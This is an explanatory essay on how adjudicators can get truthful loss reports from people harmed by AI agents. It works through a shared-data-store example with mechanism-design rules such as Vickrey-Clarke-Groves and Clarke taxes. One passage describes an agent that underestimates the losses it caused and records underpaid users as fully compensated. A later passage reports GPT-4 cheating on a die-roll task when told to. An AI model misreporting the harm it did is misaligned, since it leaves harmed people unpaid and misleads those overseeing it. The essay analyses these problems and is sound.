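# Getting truthful loss reports from people harmed by AI agents

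## Who puts a number on harm done by an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out tasks with little human supervision. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, distinguishes agents, which order groceries, book flights and operate other software on someone's behalf, from earlier language models, which produce text on request. Some agent actions harm other people. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for its other users. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to agents' actions and lists liability, which makes the responsible party pay afterwards, among the usual remedies.

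Much of the legal debate is about who should pay for the harm. Since January 2026, for example, California law has barred anyone who develops, modifies or uses an AI system from arguing in court that the AI itself caused the harm, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Once a court has decided who must pay, it still needs to know how much they owe.

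The operator is the person or company that runs the agent and would pay for the harm. A harmed party is anyone who loses by the agent's action, and a harmed party who asks for payment is a claimant. The loss is the amount of money that would leave the harmed party as well off as before the harm. This amount can be hard to determine, since people often want more for giving a thing up than they would pay to get it. The report is the figure the harmed party states for the loss, true or not.

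### A shared data store

Suppose an agent manages its operator's files in a data store that several businesses share. Reorganising the store overnight would gain the operator 100, but three other users would lose. User A would have to correct scripts that point to the old file locations, a loss of 10. User B would miss a morning deadline because an overnight job would fail, a loss of 30. User C would have to rebuild an index, a loss of 50. The losses total 90, so the reorganisation would produce a net gain of 10, and the operator could compensate all three users in full.

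Everyone knows the gain is 100, but only A knows A's loss, and the same is true of B and C. The adjudicator, an independent body that checks evidence and orders payment, knows none of the three losses. *Mechanism Design for the Environment* (Baliga and Maskin, 2003) studies a problem with the same structure, in which several communities pollute the air or water they share. Each community alone knows how much it would benefit from a clean-up, and the government has to rely on what the communities announce.

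### When the agent does the valuing

An operator might promise that its agent will leave no one worse off, because the agent will either avoid harmful actions or pay for the harm. Whether the agent keeps that promise depends on the losses it estimates for A, B and C. Suppose it estimates 1, 3 and 5, when their true losses total 90. It pays out 9 and records all three users as fully compensated, but they are 81 short. The operator keeps 91 of the 100 it gained from the reorganisation. Low estimates also lead the agent to take actions it should avoid. If the reorganisation were worth only 60 to the operator, it would cause a net loss of 30, but the agent's accounts would still show a profit of 51.

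An agent can underestimate the harm it caused without lying. The party that trains or configures it influences its estimates and saves more money the further they fall below the actual harm.

Researchers working on safe agents faced the valuation problem early. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described a robot that knocks over a vase because its designer rewarded it only for moving a box, and considered penalizing any change the robot makes to its surroundings. Such a penalty needs no valuations, so it cannot separate a change that nobody minds from one that ruins somebody. In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues instead gave the agent an estimate of what other people value. In one version, the agent loses reward if it leaves others with worse prospects than they had at the start, and earns nothing extra for improving them. The researchers noted that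 such an agent might still cause harm and then do just enough good to cancel it out. How much is enough depends on the values that the agent attributes to others. Experimenters can write those values down themselves in a small simulated world, but an operator who does the same has money at stake.

Even an honest valuer must decide what to compare the outcome with. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define the amount of harm, in essence, as

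harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

where u is how well off the person ends up, u′ is how well off they would have been had the agent acted differently, and d is a default, the level of well-being against which harm counts. For User C, measured in money, u is −50 and u′ is 0. With a default of 0 the harm is 50. If the operator argues that anyone on a shared store should expect disruption worth about 40, then d is −40 and the harm drops to 10, though nobody has disputed a single fact about the index.

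Similar disputes could arise outside data storage. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a self-driving car that finds a stationary vehicle in its path. The car would hit it in 8 seconds, but the standard time allowed for a driver to take control is 10 seconds, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures the driver, Bob. The manufacturer compares his injury with the worse one he would have suffered in the collision. Bob compares it with walking away unhurt, which he says he would have managed if the car had alerted him. The paper's formal analysis shows exactly where they disagree but is not meant to settle the dispute. The choice of comparison therefore affects how much money the harm is valued at, and when the agent does the valuing, the operator's side makes that choice. The operator's side often holds the evidence too. *Holding Agents Accountable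 with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that a user's claim may depend on logs held by the provider, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 terms generally cap liability at twelve months of fees.

### When the harmed party does the valuing

Asking A, B and C to report their own losses is the natural remedy, but it replaces understatement with overstatement if the operator must pay whatever they report. A can report 40 instead of 10 and receive 30 more. The overstatement may also do more damage than overcharging the operator. With A at 40, the reports total 120, and an adjudicator who believed them would block a reorganisation that is in fact worthwhile.

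Companies face the same temptation when they tell environmental regulators what it would cost them to cut emissions, because only the companies know. The Nobel Prize's *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel for 2007* describes the general remedy, which is to give a company that claims high costs a reason to keep its activity low. Otherwise, every company will claim high costs. The claim must come with a consequence that a company with low costs would rather avoid.

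Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish two kinds of legal protection that differ in who sets the value of what is protected. Under a property rule, anyone who wants what the owner has must buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it if they pay a value determined by "some organ of the state", even if the owner would have asked for more.

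Neither a user veto nor a value set by the adjudicator works well for the data store. If each user has a veto and holds out for just 4 more than they would lose, the users' demands total 102. The operator then refuses, and a deal that could have left all four parties better off falls through. If the adjudicator sets the value instead, the adjudicator has to guess, and a reasonable guess would be an average loss of 30, paid to each user.

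### One loss figure, three jobs

That flat award of 30 charges the operator 90, which is exactly the harm done, and it leads to the right decision because 90 is less than 100. It fails only as compensation, since A receives 20 too much and C receives 20 too little.

A loss figure can be used to compensate the harmed party, to charge the operator (which gives the operator a reason to take care), and to decide whether the action should happen. Courts usually use one number for the first two purposes, because the plaintiff receives what the defendant pays. *Decoupling Liability* (Polinsky and Che, 1991) analyzes the case where the two amounts differ and the government keeps or supplies the difference.

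In the paper's model, a victim sues only if the award is larger than their own legal costs. The injurer decides how careful to be based on the average bill for an accident, which is the chance of a suit multiplied by the sum of the payment and the injurer's legal costs. Suppose victims' legal costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the injurer's are 10. If the award and the payment are both 50, half the victims sue and the average bill is 30. If the payment rises to 90 and the award falls to 30, only three victims in ten sue, but each suit costs the injurer 100, so the average bill is still 30. The injurer takes as much care as before, and the parties spend less on litigation. At the time of the paper, some American states already split punitive damages in a similar way between plaintiffs and public funds. Plaintiffs kept 67% in Colorado, 40% in Florida and 25% in Iowa under certain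 circumstances.

The argument shows that the victim's award can differ from the operator's charge without weakening the operator's incentives, but not that it should differ in this direction. Polinsky and Che minimise the total cost of precautions, accidents and litigation, and they treat payments between the parties as transfers. Undercompensating a victim therefore adds nothing to their total, so their result doesn't help an operator who has promised to leave nobody worse off. They also note in a footnote that if awards exceed the operator's payment, people may invent harms to collect the difference.

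Compensation and charge can also differ when someone else has already covered the victim's loss. If C's insurer covers the cost of the index, C needs no further money, but the operator's agent has still done 50 worth of damage. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) gives the example of theft, which is still harmful even if someone else reimburses the victim.

Deciding whether an action should go ahead takes less information than calculating either payment. Calabresi and Melamed's test of economic efficiency is whether those who gain from a change could compensate those who lose and still be better off. An action can pass even if nobody is actually compensated. In the data store example, the adjudicator only has to know whether the three losses add up to more or less than 100. If A reported a loss of 19 instead of 10, the total would be 99 and the decision would be the same. If A reported 21, the total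 would be 101 and the adjudicator would wrongly stop the reorganisation.

Adding up losses treats a unit of harm to one person as equal to a unit of harm to anyone else, which Beckers and colleagues identify as a problem. They compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One harms people at random, and the other harms only members of a single poor minority. Most of us would judge the two policies differently, even though the total harm is the same.

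*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a scheme for governing deployed agents in which people can commit resources to an objection. The size of their compensation depends on an independent finding of harm, not on how much they committed.

### What a good rule would have to do

A mechanism is a fixed rule that turns reports, and any evidence, into decisions and payments. The idea comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who treated markets and other institutions as systems in which people send messages and a rule assigns an outcome to every combination of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007).

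A mechanism is truthful, or "incentive-compatible" as economists call it, if no one gains by misstating a loss. In the strong sense of the term, telling the truth is each person's best choice whatever the others report. In the weak sense, it is the best choice for anyone who expects the others to be truthful.

Rules that look fair can easily fail even the weak test. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, imagines a seller to whom an object is worth either $0 or $80 and a buyer to whom it is worth either $100 or $20, with each possibility equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between them. A seller whose true value is $0 sells at $10 or $50 if he reports it truthfully, for an average profit of $30. If he claims $80, he loses the sale to the $20 buyer but sells to the $100 buyer at $90,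 which raises his average profit to $45 and gives him a reason to lie.

Myerson fixes this by making the lie less rewarding. When one side claims to be reluctant and the other admits to being eager, the mediator allows the trade only five times in six, at a price that gives the eager side a profit of $20. The seller's average profit is now $33.33 whether he lies or not, and honesty becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by lying if the other is honest. Under this rule, though, the two sides miss a trade that would have benefited them both one time in twelve.

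The budget balance condition requires that the compensation paid out not exceed what the operator pays in. Otherwise, a taxpayer or another outsider has to make up the shortfall. Baliga and Maskin call this condition feasibility and use "balance" only for the stricter case in which payments in and out are equal.

Voluntary participation here means that no harmed party ends up worse off than if the agent had not acted. In the textbook version, no one is worse off for taking part in the mechanism, which suits a buyer who can decline to buy. B cannot opt out of a reorganisation that already happened overnight, so the fair comparison is with what would have happened if the agent had left the store alone. This is the same as the operator's original promise, except that it uses true losses instead of the agent's estimates.

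A mechanism can include any number of forms, hearings and rounds of bargaining, but a designer doesn't have to consider every possibility. Under the revelation principle, any outcome that people reach in equilibrium under some mechanism can also be reached under one that asks them for their private information and gives them reason to answer truthfully. The designer can therefore search only among rules that make truthful reporting worthwhile. If none of those produces the desired result, no other rule will.

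For example, a claims office might halve every claim and set penalties so that each claimant does best by asking for exactly twice their loss. A second office could ask for the loss, double the answer itself, and then apply the same halving and penalties. Claimants would then do best by reporting their true loss, and they would receive the same amounts as under the first office.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cautions that a mechanism may have several equilibria, so people may not end up in a good one even if it exists. Myerson's version of the principle relies on a trustworthy mediator who hears from each person separately and in confidence. In his repaired trading plan, a seller with a true value of $0 would go back to lying if he found out that the buyer had admitted to a value of $100, because claiming $80 would bring him $66.67 on average and honesty only $50.

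## Why payment alone cannot make a claimant truthful

Suppose the overnight reorganisation of the data store has gone ahead, and A has lost 10, B 30 and C 50. The adjudicator wants to pay each of them what they lost but knows the losses only from their reports. By the revelation principle, the adjudicator need only consider rules under which nobody gains by misstating a loss. Under four fairly ordinary assumptions, the payment under any such rule does not depend on what the claimant reports.

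### Two claimants, one payment

The assumptions are:

1. The harm has already happened, and no report can undo it.
2. The report changes the claimant's payment and nothing else.
3. Every claimant wants more money, whatever they lost.
4. No evidence, including what other people report, bears on whether the report is true.

Let p(r) be the payment to someone who reports a loss of r. If A reports truthfully, A ends up with p(10) − 10. If A copies C's report, A ends up with p(50) − 10. A has no reason to copy C only if

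p(10) ≥ p(50).

C chooses between p(50) − 50 and p(10) − 50, and has no reason to copy A only if

p(50) ≥ p(10).

Both conditions hold only when p(10) = p(50). The losses don't affect the comparison because A has lost 10 and C has lost 50 whatever they report. The same argument applies to any other pair of losses, so under these assumptions a truthful rule must pay the same amount for every report.

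Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, proved a version of this for a contract between two people, one of whom has an income that the other can see only through a costly check. The payment must be the same for all incomes that the contract leaves unchecked. Townsend also read the model as a theory of insurance. The policyholder receives nothing for any unverified loss, which would explain why policies have deductibles.

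The result holds even when the adjudicator is the only one who doesn't know the truth. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2021) gives the example of a firm that sues its supplier over allegedly defective parts. Both sides know whether the parts were defective, but either way the plaintiff wants a large penalty and the defendant a small one. Without evidence, a judge who wants to be sure of the outcome can only impose the same penalty whether or not the parts were defective.

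A flat payment is truthful only in a trivial sense, because A gains nothing by lying or by being honest. The adjudicator would pay the same amount without reading the reports, so it has to base that amount on other information.

The flat payment also has to go to people who lost nothing. The argument covers a loss of 0 too, so p(0) must equal p(10) and p(50). If seven more businesses kept files in the store and came to no harm, each of them could also collect the flat 30, and the operator would pay 300 for a harm of 90. So in practice, even a flat payment requires the adjudicator to be able to check who was harmed. For a data store, access logs might show this.

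### Dropping an assumption

Any rule that pays A and C according to their losses, and still keeps them honest, must break at least one of the assumptions.

If the adjudicator asks for reports before the reorganisation, those reports can determine whether the harm happens. A user who exaggerates might then stop an action they would have been compensated for, while one who reports too little might let through an action that leaves them worse off.

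Owners can also commit to a figure before anyone knows whether there will be any harm, and pay a fee or tax that rises with the figure. The report then affects more than the compensation, because a high figure costs the owner money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

Evidence gives the adjudicator more options, whether it comes from random audits or from the claimants themselves. It can help even against a lie that nobody can disprove. Banerjee and colleagues imagine a government that must judge whether a building project poses a low, medium or high threat to the environment. Suppose the threat is medium, but an environmental group says it is high. Nobody can prove the group wrong, but if the threat were high, the group would have proof, and it has none. Similarly, a broken index might leave an error log that C can produce and A cannot. Banerjee and colleagues show that such a difference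 in the available evidence, however slight, is enough to support different outcomes. But their model assumes that all the parties know the truth, and the operator of the data store doesn't know what C lost.

Other people's reports are also evidence. Suppose an airline loses two identical antiques that belong to two travellers. If it fines both whenever their claims differ, neither gains by lying alone, but both may name the same inflated price. *Mechanism Design when players' Preferences and information coincide* (Caffera, Dubra and Figueroa, 2016) shows that a small chance of inspection and a small fine are enough to prevent this shared lie, but that it persists without inspections. The scheme needs at least two claimants who know the same fact, because a lone claimant facing such small penalties would ask for the maximum.

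That leaves the assumption that everyone wants more money whatever they lost. The adjudicator can avoid relying on it by offering something other than money. As Caffera and colleagues point out, designers usually get people to reveal their situations by letting them choose from a menu, which works only if people in different situations want different things. The adjudicator could offer each user either 10 in cash or a rebuilt index at the operator's expense. C takes the index, which is worth 50 to C, and A, whose index is fine, takes the cash. Both have told the truth about their losses by choosing what they prefer. This works only when somebody can restore what was lost, so it doesn't work for B's missed deadline.

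The other way round it is to suppose that some people would rather be honest than rich.

### Do people lie whenever it pays?

People mostly don't lie for money, at least in laboratories. In the standard experiment, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and higher numbers pay more. Nobody can tell whether a particular participant lied, but researchers can compare the group's reports with what a fair die would produce.

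*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 means that a group earned what honest people would earn on average and 1 means that everyone claimed the top prize, the average was 0.234. People gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If claims worked the same way, with a ceiling of 100 and true losses averaging 50, an office that paid whatever people asked for would pay about 62 per claim. That is about 12 more than the average loss, but far less than the 100 that the third assumption predicts.

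The result held when the stakes rose from a few cents to $50, and in nearly a dozen studies where the money came from another participant rather than the experimenter.

Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, give a reason to be careful with the finding about stakes. They had students at a Californian university roll a die and paid them between $1 and $50 for reporting a five, which about 17% should roll by chance. At $1, 25% reported a five, and at $50 only 23% did, so higher stakes seemed to make no difference. The researchers suspected that participants were afraid of getting caught, and more so when more money was involved. They therefore changed the game so that nobody could check the reports: participants thought of a number, rolled the die and reported whether the two matched. Now 32% reported a match at $1 and 49% at $50. Among participants who didn't get a match,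 the estimated share who lied roughly doubled, from 18% to 39%. In a version where a false report took the money from another participant, reported matches rose from 28% to 49%.

Some of the honesty in the die-rolling studies therefore came from caution. Further experiments by Abeler and colleagues, with more than 1,600 participants, support this. People exaggerated less when the experimenters could see the true result, even though lying carried no penalty. As the true share of high results rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied upwards grew by almost 30 percentage points, presumably because a high report no longer looked suspicious. The researchers conclude that people care both about being honest and about looking honest. This creates a problem for an adjudicator dealing with a large incident, because if an agent really has cost hundreds of users a lot of money, an invented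 large loss will look like the real ones.

Suppose that any lie, large or small, causes the liar discomfort equivalent to losing k. A now stays honest as long as p(50) − k is no more than p(10), so C's payment can exceed A's by as much as k. To pay both of them exactly what they lost, the adjudicator needs k to be at least 40 for everyone who lost 10. *Screening Under Fixed Cost of Misrepresentation* (Severinov and Tam, 2019) analyses problems of this kind and finds that small lies, which normally constrain a designer most, stop mattering. If a small lie feels as bad as a large one, the main concern is people who exaggerate a lot. Real people don't fit this assumption so neatly. In the die-rolling studies, participants also reported too many fives when six was the best number, which looks like an attempt to gain something without looking like a liar. Claimants who pad a bill are probably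 doing much the same.

The laboratory figures may not carry over to large claims. The most anyone could gain was $50, and Kajackaite and Gneezy ask what people would do for $500. Losses, unlike die rolls, often have no maximum and no single right answer, and someone who values a missed deadline at 60 instead of 30 may not think of it as lying. Abeler and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, and add that dishonest people may be the ones who choose to take part. This is a bigger worry for a claims office than for a laboratory, because without a ceiling on claims a single dishonest claimant can cost more than all the honest ones together.

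Harmed parties might also lie more because they feel wronged. Kajackaite and Gneezy tested this by making some participants type up questionnaires for 15 minutes without pay before they rolled the die. These participants did not cheat significantly more than the others, but 15 minutes of unpaid work is a much smaller grievance than a wrecked index.

Claimants may also have an AI system write their claims, which can make false reports more likely. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes 13 studies, published in *Nature* in 2025, with more than 8,000 participants. When people reported die rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they had an AI system report for them and had to give it exact rules, about 75% were. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, between 12% and 16%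 were. When told outright to cheat on the die roll, GPT-4 did so 93% of the time and human assistants 42%. A business that tells its software to "recover our losses from last night" is giving an instruction much closer to the dial setting than to reporting the loss itself.

An adjudicator can still make honesty easier. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) studied rules that could lead either to the result the designer wanted or to one that suited the workers better. More workers told the truth when the available messages made it explicit that a misreport was a lie. A claims form could do the same by having people sign the sentence "I lost 50" instead of filling in an amount requested. This costs almost nothing and probably helps, but it won't deter a claimant who doesn't mind lying.

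### Charging one sum and paying another

If the adjudicator can't rely on honesty and has no other information about individual losses, it can only pay each victim a flat sum that doesn't depend on anyone's report. This needn't ruin the operator's incentives if the operator's charge is set separately from the victims' award, as in Polinsky and Che's decoupled system. The adjudicator can estimate the total harm from past incidents or system logs and charge the operator that amount, while still paying victims the flat sum.

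In Polinsky and Che's model, every victim suffers the same loss, so nobody has anything to misreport, and they did not design their scheme to make claimants truthful. They suggest a rule of thumb under which victims would receive a fraction of the defendant's payment for small losses and a multiple of it for large ones. That would be a poor rule for an adjudicator who has to ask claimants how large their losses are, because exaggerating would raise both the defendant's payment and the proportion of it that the claimant receives.

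Their main result, that the defendant's payment should be as high as possible, does not apply here either. It assumes that the injurer chooses only how careful to be. The data store's operator also decides whether to act, and a charge of 150 for a harm of 90 would deter a reorganisation worth 100. *The Optimal Decoupled Liabilities*, which drops the assumption that both sides know everything about the case, still finds that the defendant should generally pay more than the plaintiff receives, but not the highest possible amount.

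People also fight harder when more is at stake. *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?* (Choi and Sanchirico, 2004) cites data in which lawyers spent more than two and a half times as many hours on the typical case worth over $500,000 as on the typical smaller one. Raising the defendant's payment may therefore add more to legal costs than lowering the plaintiff's award saves, especially in large cases against rich defendants. Operators of widely used agents would often be rich. They would no doubt dispute a published schedule of charges, but it would leave them less to dispute in each case.

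A state that takes more from defendants than it gives to plaintiffs creates a further problem when the victims are also the operator's customers. *Decoupling as Transactions Tax* points out that the state is then in effect taxing the dealings between the two. This matters less when the victims are strangers, who never agreed to deal with the operator.

The objection most relevant to flat payments concerns what victims do before an accident. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2013), in *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria*, consider accidents that either side could prevent. In their example, the injurer can prevent a fatal accident for 20 and the victim can prevent it for 40. The injurer would owe the victim's family 100, so it ought to spend the 20. But no payment can compensate the victim, so the victim has a strong reason to spend the 40, and an injurer who expects this can spend nothing.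 If each relies on the other, neither takes care and the victim dies. D'Antoni and Tabbach see a similar contest at pedestrian crossings. Drivers usually stop for pedestrians in parts of the United States and Canada, but in Italy and Israel pedestrians have to look out for themselves, although the liability rules are much the same.

D'Antoni and Tabbach apply the objection both to decoupling and to awards based on average harm, so it covers a flat payment whichever way the payment is classified. Suppose C could avoid the loss of 50 by keeping a spare copy of the index, at a cost of 15, while the agent could preserve the original for 5. With a flat payment of 30, C would be 20 short after a reorganisation, so the copy is worth buying. If the operator expects C to buy it, the agent won't preserve the original, and C and the operator together spend 10 more than necessary. With full compensation,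 C would not buy the copy, and the operator would have to spend the 5.

The objection is sound, but it applies only when the harmed party can foresee the harm and prevent it for less than the uncompensated part of the loss. If the copy cost 25, C would not buy it. Strangers who have never heard of the agent can't take precautions against it, but regular users of a shared store can, and they are also the people most likely to know the size of the flat payment. Raising the payment to 36 would persuade C not to buy the copy, but A, who loses only 10, would also receive 36. A would then gain 26 and have good reason to leave the old scripts in the agent's way.

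## Reports that decide whether the action goes ahead

An adjudicator who asks for loss reports the evening before the reorganisation can use them to decide whether it goes ahead, which makes it risky for users to exaggerate or understate their losses. Economists have used this idea to design rules under which each user does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report. The difficulty is funding these rules.

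### One user and a random offer

Suppose only C would lose from the reorganisation, and the agent may not start without C's agreement. The adjudicator asks C to name the smallest sum C would accept, then draws an offer at random between 0 and 100. If the offer is at least as high as C's figure, the reorganisation goes ahead and C receives the offer. If it is lower, the reorganisation doesn't happen and nobody pays anything.

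C's true loss is 50, and C cannot do better than report 50. If C reports 70 and the offer turns out to be 60, C misses a profit of 10. If C reports 30 and the offer is 40, the reorganisation goes ahead and C loses 10. For offers above 70 or below 30, neither false report changes the outcome. C's report determines which offers C accepts but does not affect their size, so a false report can only lead C to refuse an offer above 50 or accept one below 50.

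Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, ran an experiment to measure how much people value different outcomes. Experimenters still use their procedure, now named after them, to find out what people would pay for an object or accept for giving it up.

The reward for honesty is small close to the truth. If all offers between 0 and 100 are equally likely, C's average profit from reporting r is

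(2500 − (r − 50)²) / 200

C's average gain is 12.50 from reporting the true figure of 50, 12 from reporting 60 and 10.50 from reporting 70. Exaggerating by 10 therefore costs C only half a unit on average. A user who mistakes the procedure for ordinary haggling, as some laboratory participants do, will hardly notice the difference.

A random offer also leads to bad decisions. If the operator would gain 60 and C would lose 50, the reorganisation is worthwhile, but C will refuse any offer below 50, and any offer above 60 costs the operator more than it gains. Only the one draw in ten that falls between 50 and 60 leaves both sides better off. An adjudicator who knows the operator's gain can avoid this by offering C 60. C then accepts whenever the loss is below 60, which is when the reorganisation is worthwhile, and C's report still doesn't affect the offer.

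### Three users and 120 to pay

The same idea works for A, B and C together. The adjudicator adds up their reports and lets the reorganisation go ahead if the total is no more than the operator's gain of 100. Each user then receives whatever remains of the 100 after subtracting the other two users' reports. With true losses of 10, 30 and 50, the payments are:

- A: 100 − 30 − 50 = 20
- B: 100 − 10 − 50 = 40
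- C: 100 − 10 − 30 = 60

Each payment is also the highest figure the user could have reported without stopping the reorganisation. Economists call this the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves.

A gains nothing by lying. If A reports 15, A still receives 20. If A reports 25, the total rises to 105, the reorganisation stops and A misses a profit of 10. If A's true loss were 25, reporting 15 would let the reorganisation go ahead, and A would receive only 20. This holds whether or not B and C are honest, so the rule is truthful in the strong sense. The payments also cover everyone's reported loss, because the reorganisation goes ahead only if each user's report is no higher than their payment.

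Baliga and Maskin explain that such rules work because the payment gives each participant a sum equal to everybody else's net benefit, so each one does best when the group does best. In the data store example, A receives 20, loses 10 and ends up 10 ahead, which is the net gain from the whole reorganisation. B and C also end up 10 ahead.

That is also why the money runs out. The reorganisation produces a net gain of 10, and three users each collect all of it. Together they receive 120, but the operator has gained only 100. With n users, a gain of G and a total loss of L, the payments exceed the gain by

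(n − 1)(G − L)

which here is 2 × 10 = 20. The shortfall grows with the number of users and also with how worthwhile the action is. If the reorganisation were worth 150 to the operator, the three users would receive 270.

Users who lose nothing can increase the amount the adjudicator owes. If seven more businesses kept files in the store and were not harmed, each could report a loss of 0 and collect 100 − 90 = 10. The adjudicator would then owe 190. As with a flat payment, someone has to check who is really affected.

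So far the adjudicator has known that the operator gains 100. If only the operator knows this and it has to hand over its whole gain, it will understate the gain. The adjudicator can prevent this by charging the operator the users' total loss of 90, which is the lowest gain at which the reorganisation would still go ahead. The operator keeps a profit of 10 and has no reason to lie, since a report above 90 doesn't change the charge and a report below 90 stops the reorganisation. But the operator now pays only 90 while the users still receive 120, so an outsider must supply the other 30. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) describes the same problem for a public agency that buys from sellers and resells to buyers, which has to pay out more than it takes in.

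The adjudicator might be able to recover the money by charging the users a fee, but to leave their incentives unchanged, they must owe it whether or not the reorganisation happens. When the operator pays in its full 100, a fee of 6.67 from each user would cover the shortfall of 20 and still leave each of them 3.33 better off. However, the adjudicator has to set the fee before knowing the losses. If C's loss were 59, each user would make a profit of 1 before the fee and be 5.67 worse off after it. If it were 70, the reorganisation would not happen, and all three would pay the fee and get nothing in return.

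According to Baliga and Maskin, no rule of this family balances its budget exactly, and in a slightly more general version of their pollution model, essentially no other rule makes efficient decisions while making truthful reporting each person's best choice whatever the others report. An adjudicator who accepts the weaker sense of truthfulness can balance the budget. Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, proposed paying each person for the average effect their report would have on the others, rather than its actual effect, with the others funding the payment. This requires everyone to know how likely each possible loss is. It can also leave individual users worse off than if the agent had done nothing. That matters less to Baliga and Maskin because they think communities sharing pollution have to be compelled to take part anyway.

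### Taxing the objector

*Multipart Pricing* (Clarke, 1971) deals with public goods, whose value people have reason to understate so that others will pay for them. In its version of the rule, nobody has a right to compensation. A participant whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to what the change costs everyone else.

Suppose C's loss is 70 instead of 50. The losses now total 110, more than the operator's gain of 100, so the reorganisation stops. Without C, the operator, A and B would have been 60 better off between them (100 − 10 − 30), so C pays 60. B's report also changes the decision, because without it the others would have gained 20 (100 − 10 − 70), so B pays 20. Without A, the others would exactly break even, so A pays nothing. C is still right to tell the truth, since paying 60 is better than losing 70. But the adjudicator has collected 80 from two people for an action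 that never happened. The economist Loren Fryxell objects to this feature of Clarke's rule, arguing that no one should pay if nothing is produced. His alternative is meant for large populations that a government can tax, and it comes close to balancing the budget as the population grows.

If C's loss is 50, the reorganisation goes ahead and no user has changed the decision. The operator pays 90 into public funds. A, B and C pay nothing, but they also receive nothing and so bear their own losses.

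Both versions give C the same incentive, because C ends up with 60 more in money if the reorganisation goes ahead than if C stops it. The compensating version pays C 60 if it goes ahead and nothing if it stops, while Clarke's pays C nothing if it goes ahead and charges C 60 for stopping it. The versions differ in whether C starts with a right to be left alone. Clarke's version never needs outside money, but an operator that has promised to leave nobody worse off cannot use it.

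### Why agreement fails in large groups

The compensating version doesn't balance its budget, and Clarke's version doesn't ensure that people would take part voluntarily. Two papers from around 1990 showed that, in large groups, a better design cannot avoid the choice between these two failures.

A small example shows the cause. Suppose each user of a store loses either 10 or 50 with equal probability, independently of other users. The operator gains 40 for each user in the store. The adjudicator only has to balance the budget on average, so a surplus on one night can cover a deficit on another.

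With two users, the operator gains 80, and the reorganisation is worthwhile unless both lose 50. If one user reports 50, it goes ahead only when the other reports 10, which happens half the time. A user who really loses 50 therefore loses 25 on average and needs an average payment of 25 to be no worse off. A user who loses only 10 could also report 50, collect the 25 and bear an average loss of 5, for a profit of 20. To make honesty as profitable, the adjudicator must pay 30 for a report of 10, because the reorganisation then always goes ahead and the user loses 10. The two kinds of user are equally common, so the adjudicator needs 55 on average to pay both users. The operator gains 80 three times out of four, or 60 on average, which is enough to cover the payments.

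With three users, the operator gains 120, and the reorganisation is worthwhile unless all three lose 50. If a user reports 50, it goes ahead three quarters of the time, so the user needs an average of 37.50 to cover the loss. A user who loses 10 could make a profit of 30 by lying, and so must receive 40 for reporting honestly. The adjudicator therefore has to pay the users 116.25 on average, but the operator's average gain is only 105. No rule can now combine truthfulness, voluntary participation, a balanced budget and the right decision every time.

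Lying becomes safer as the number of users grows. With two users, a false report of 50 stops the reorganisation half the time. With three it does so a quarter of the time, and with a hundred almost never. When a report no longer affects the decision, it changes only the payment, so the adjudicator again has to pay everyone the same amount. That amount must be 50 to satisfy the users who lose most, but the operator gains only 40 per user. The reorganisation therefore won't go ahead in a large store, even though the average loss is only 30 and so everyone can be almost certain that it is worthwhile.

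Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, proved that when a firm wants to pollute and each resident has a right to clean air, the residents' incentive to overstate the harm makes it impossible, as their number grows, for the firm to compensate them and still make a profit. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered any yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent. If people's private values are independent, the probability that the group says yes when yes is efficient falls towards zero as the group grows. They gave an example where this happens even though everybody knows that yes is efficient.

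Their assumption that losses are independent matters, because Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, found that efficient decisions become possible in large groups when losses are correlated. But some correlation may not be enough. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, studied rules that ignore who made which report, and allowed neighbours to know a lot about each other. They found that under these rules, either almost nothing changes in a large group or somebody has to accept a change against their will. A rule that took account of who knows what about whom might do better, but they think it would usually be too complicated to run.

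Lehrer and Neeman give American oil fields as a practical example. Owners of neighbouring wells generally agree that a field produces more value if they run it as a single unit, but they also have to agree on how to divide the proceeds. In 1975, more than a century after the first American oil discovery, up to 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully unified. Differences in what the owners knew were probably not the only obstacle, but Lehrer and Neeman cite case studies in which such reforms went more slowly when more people were involved and their gains and losses were less certain.

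### Giving each side part of the right

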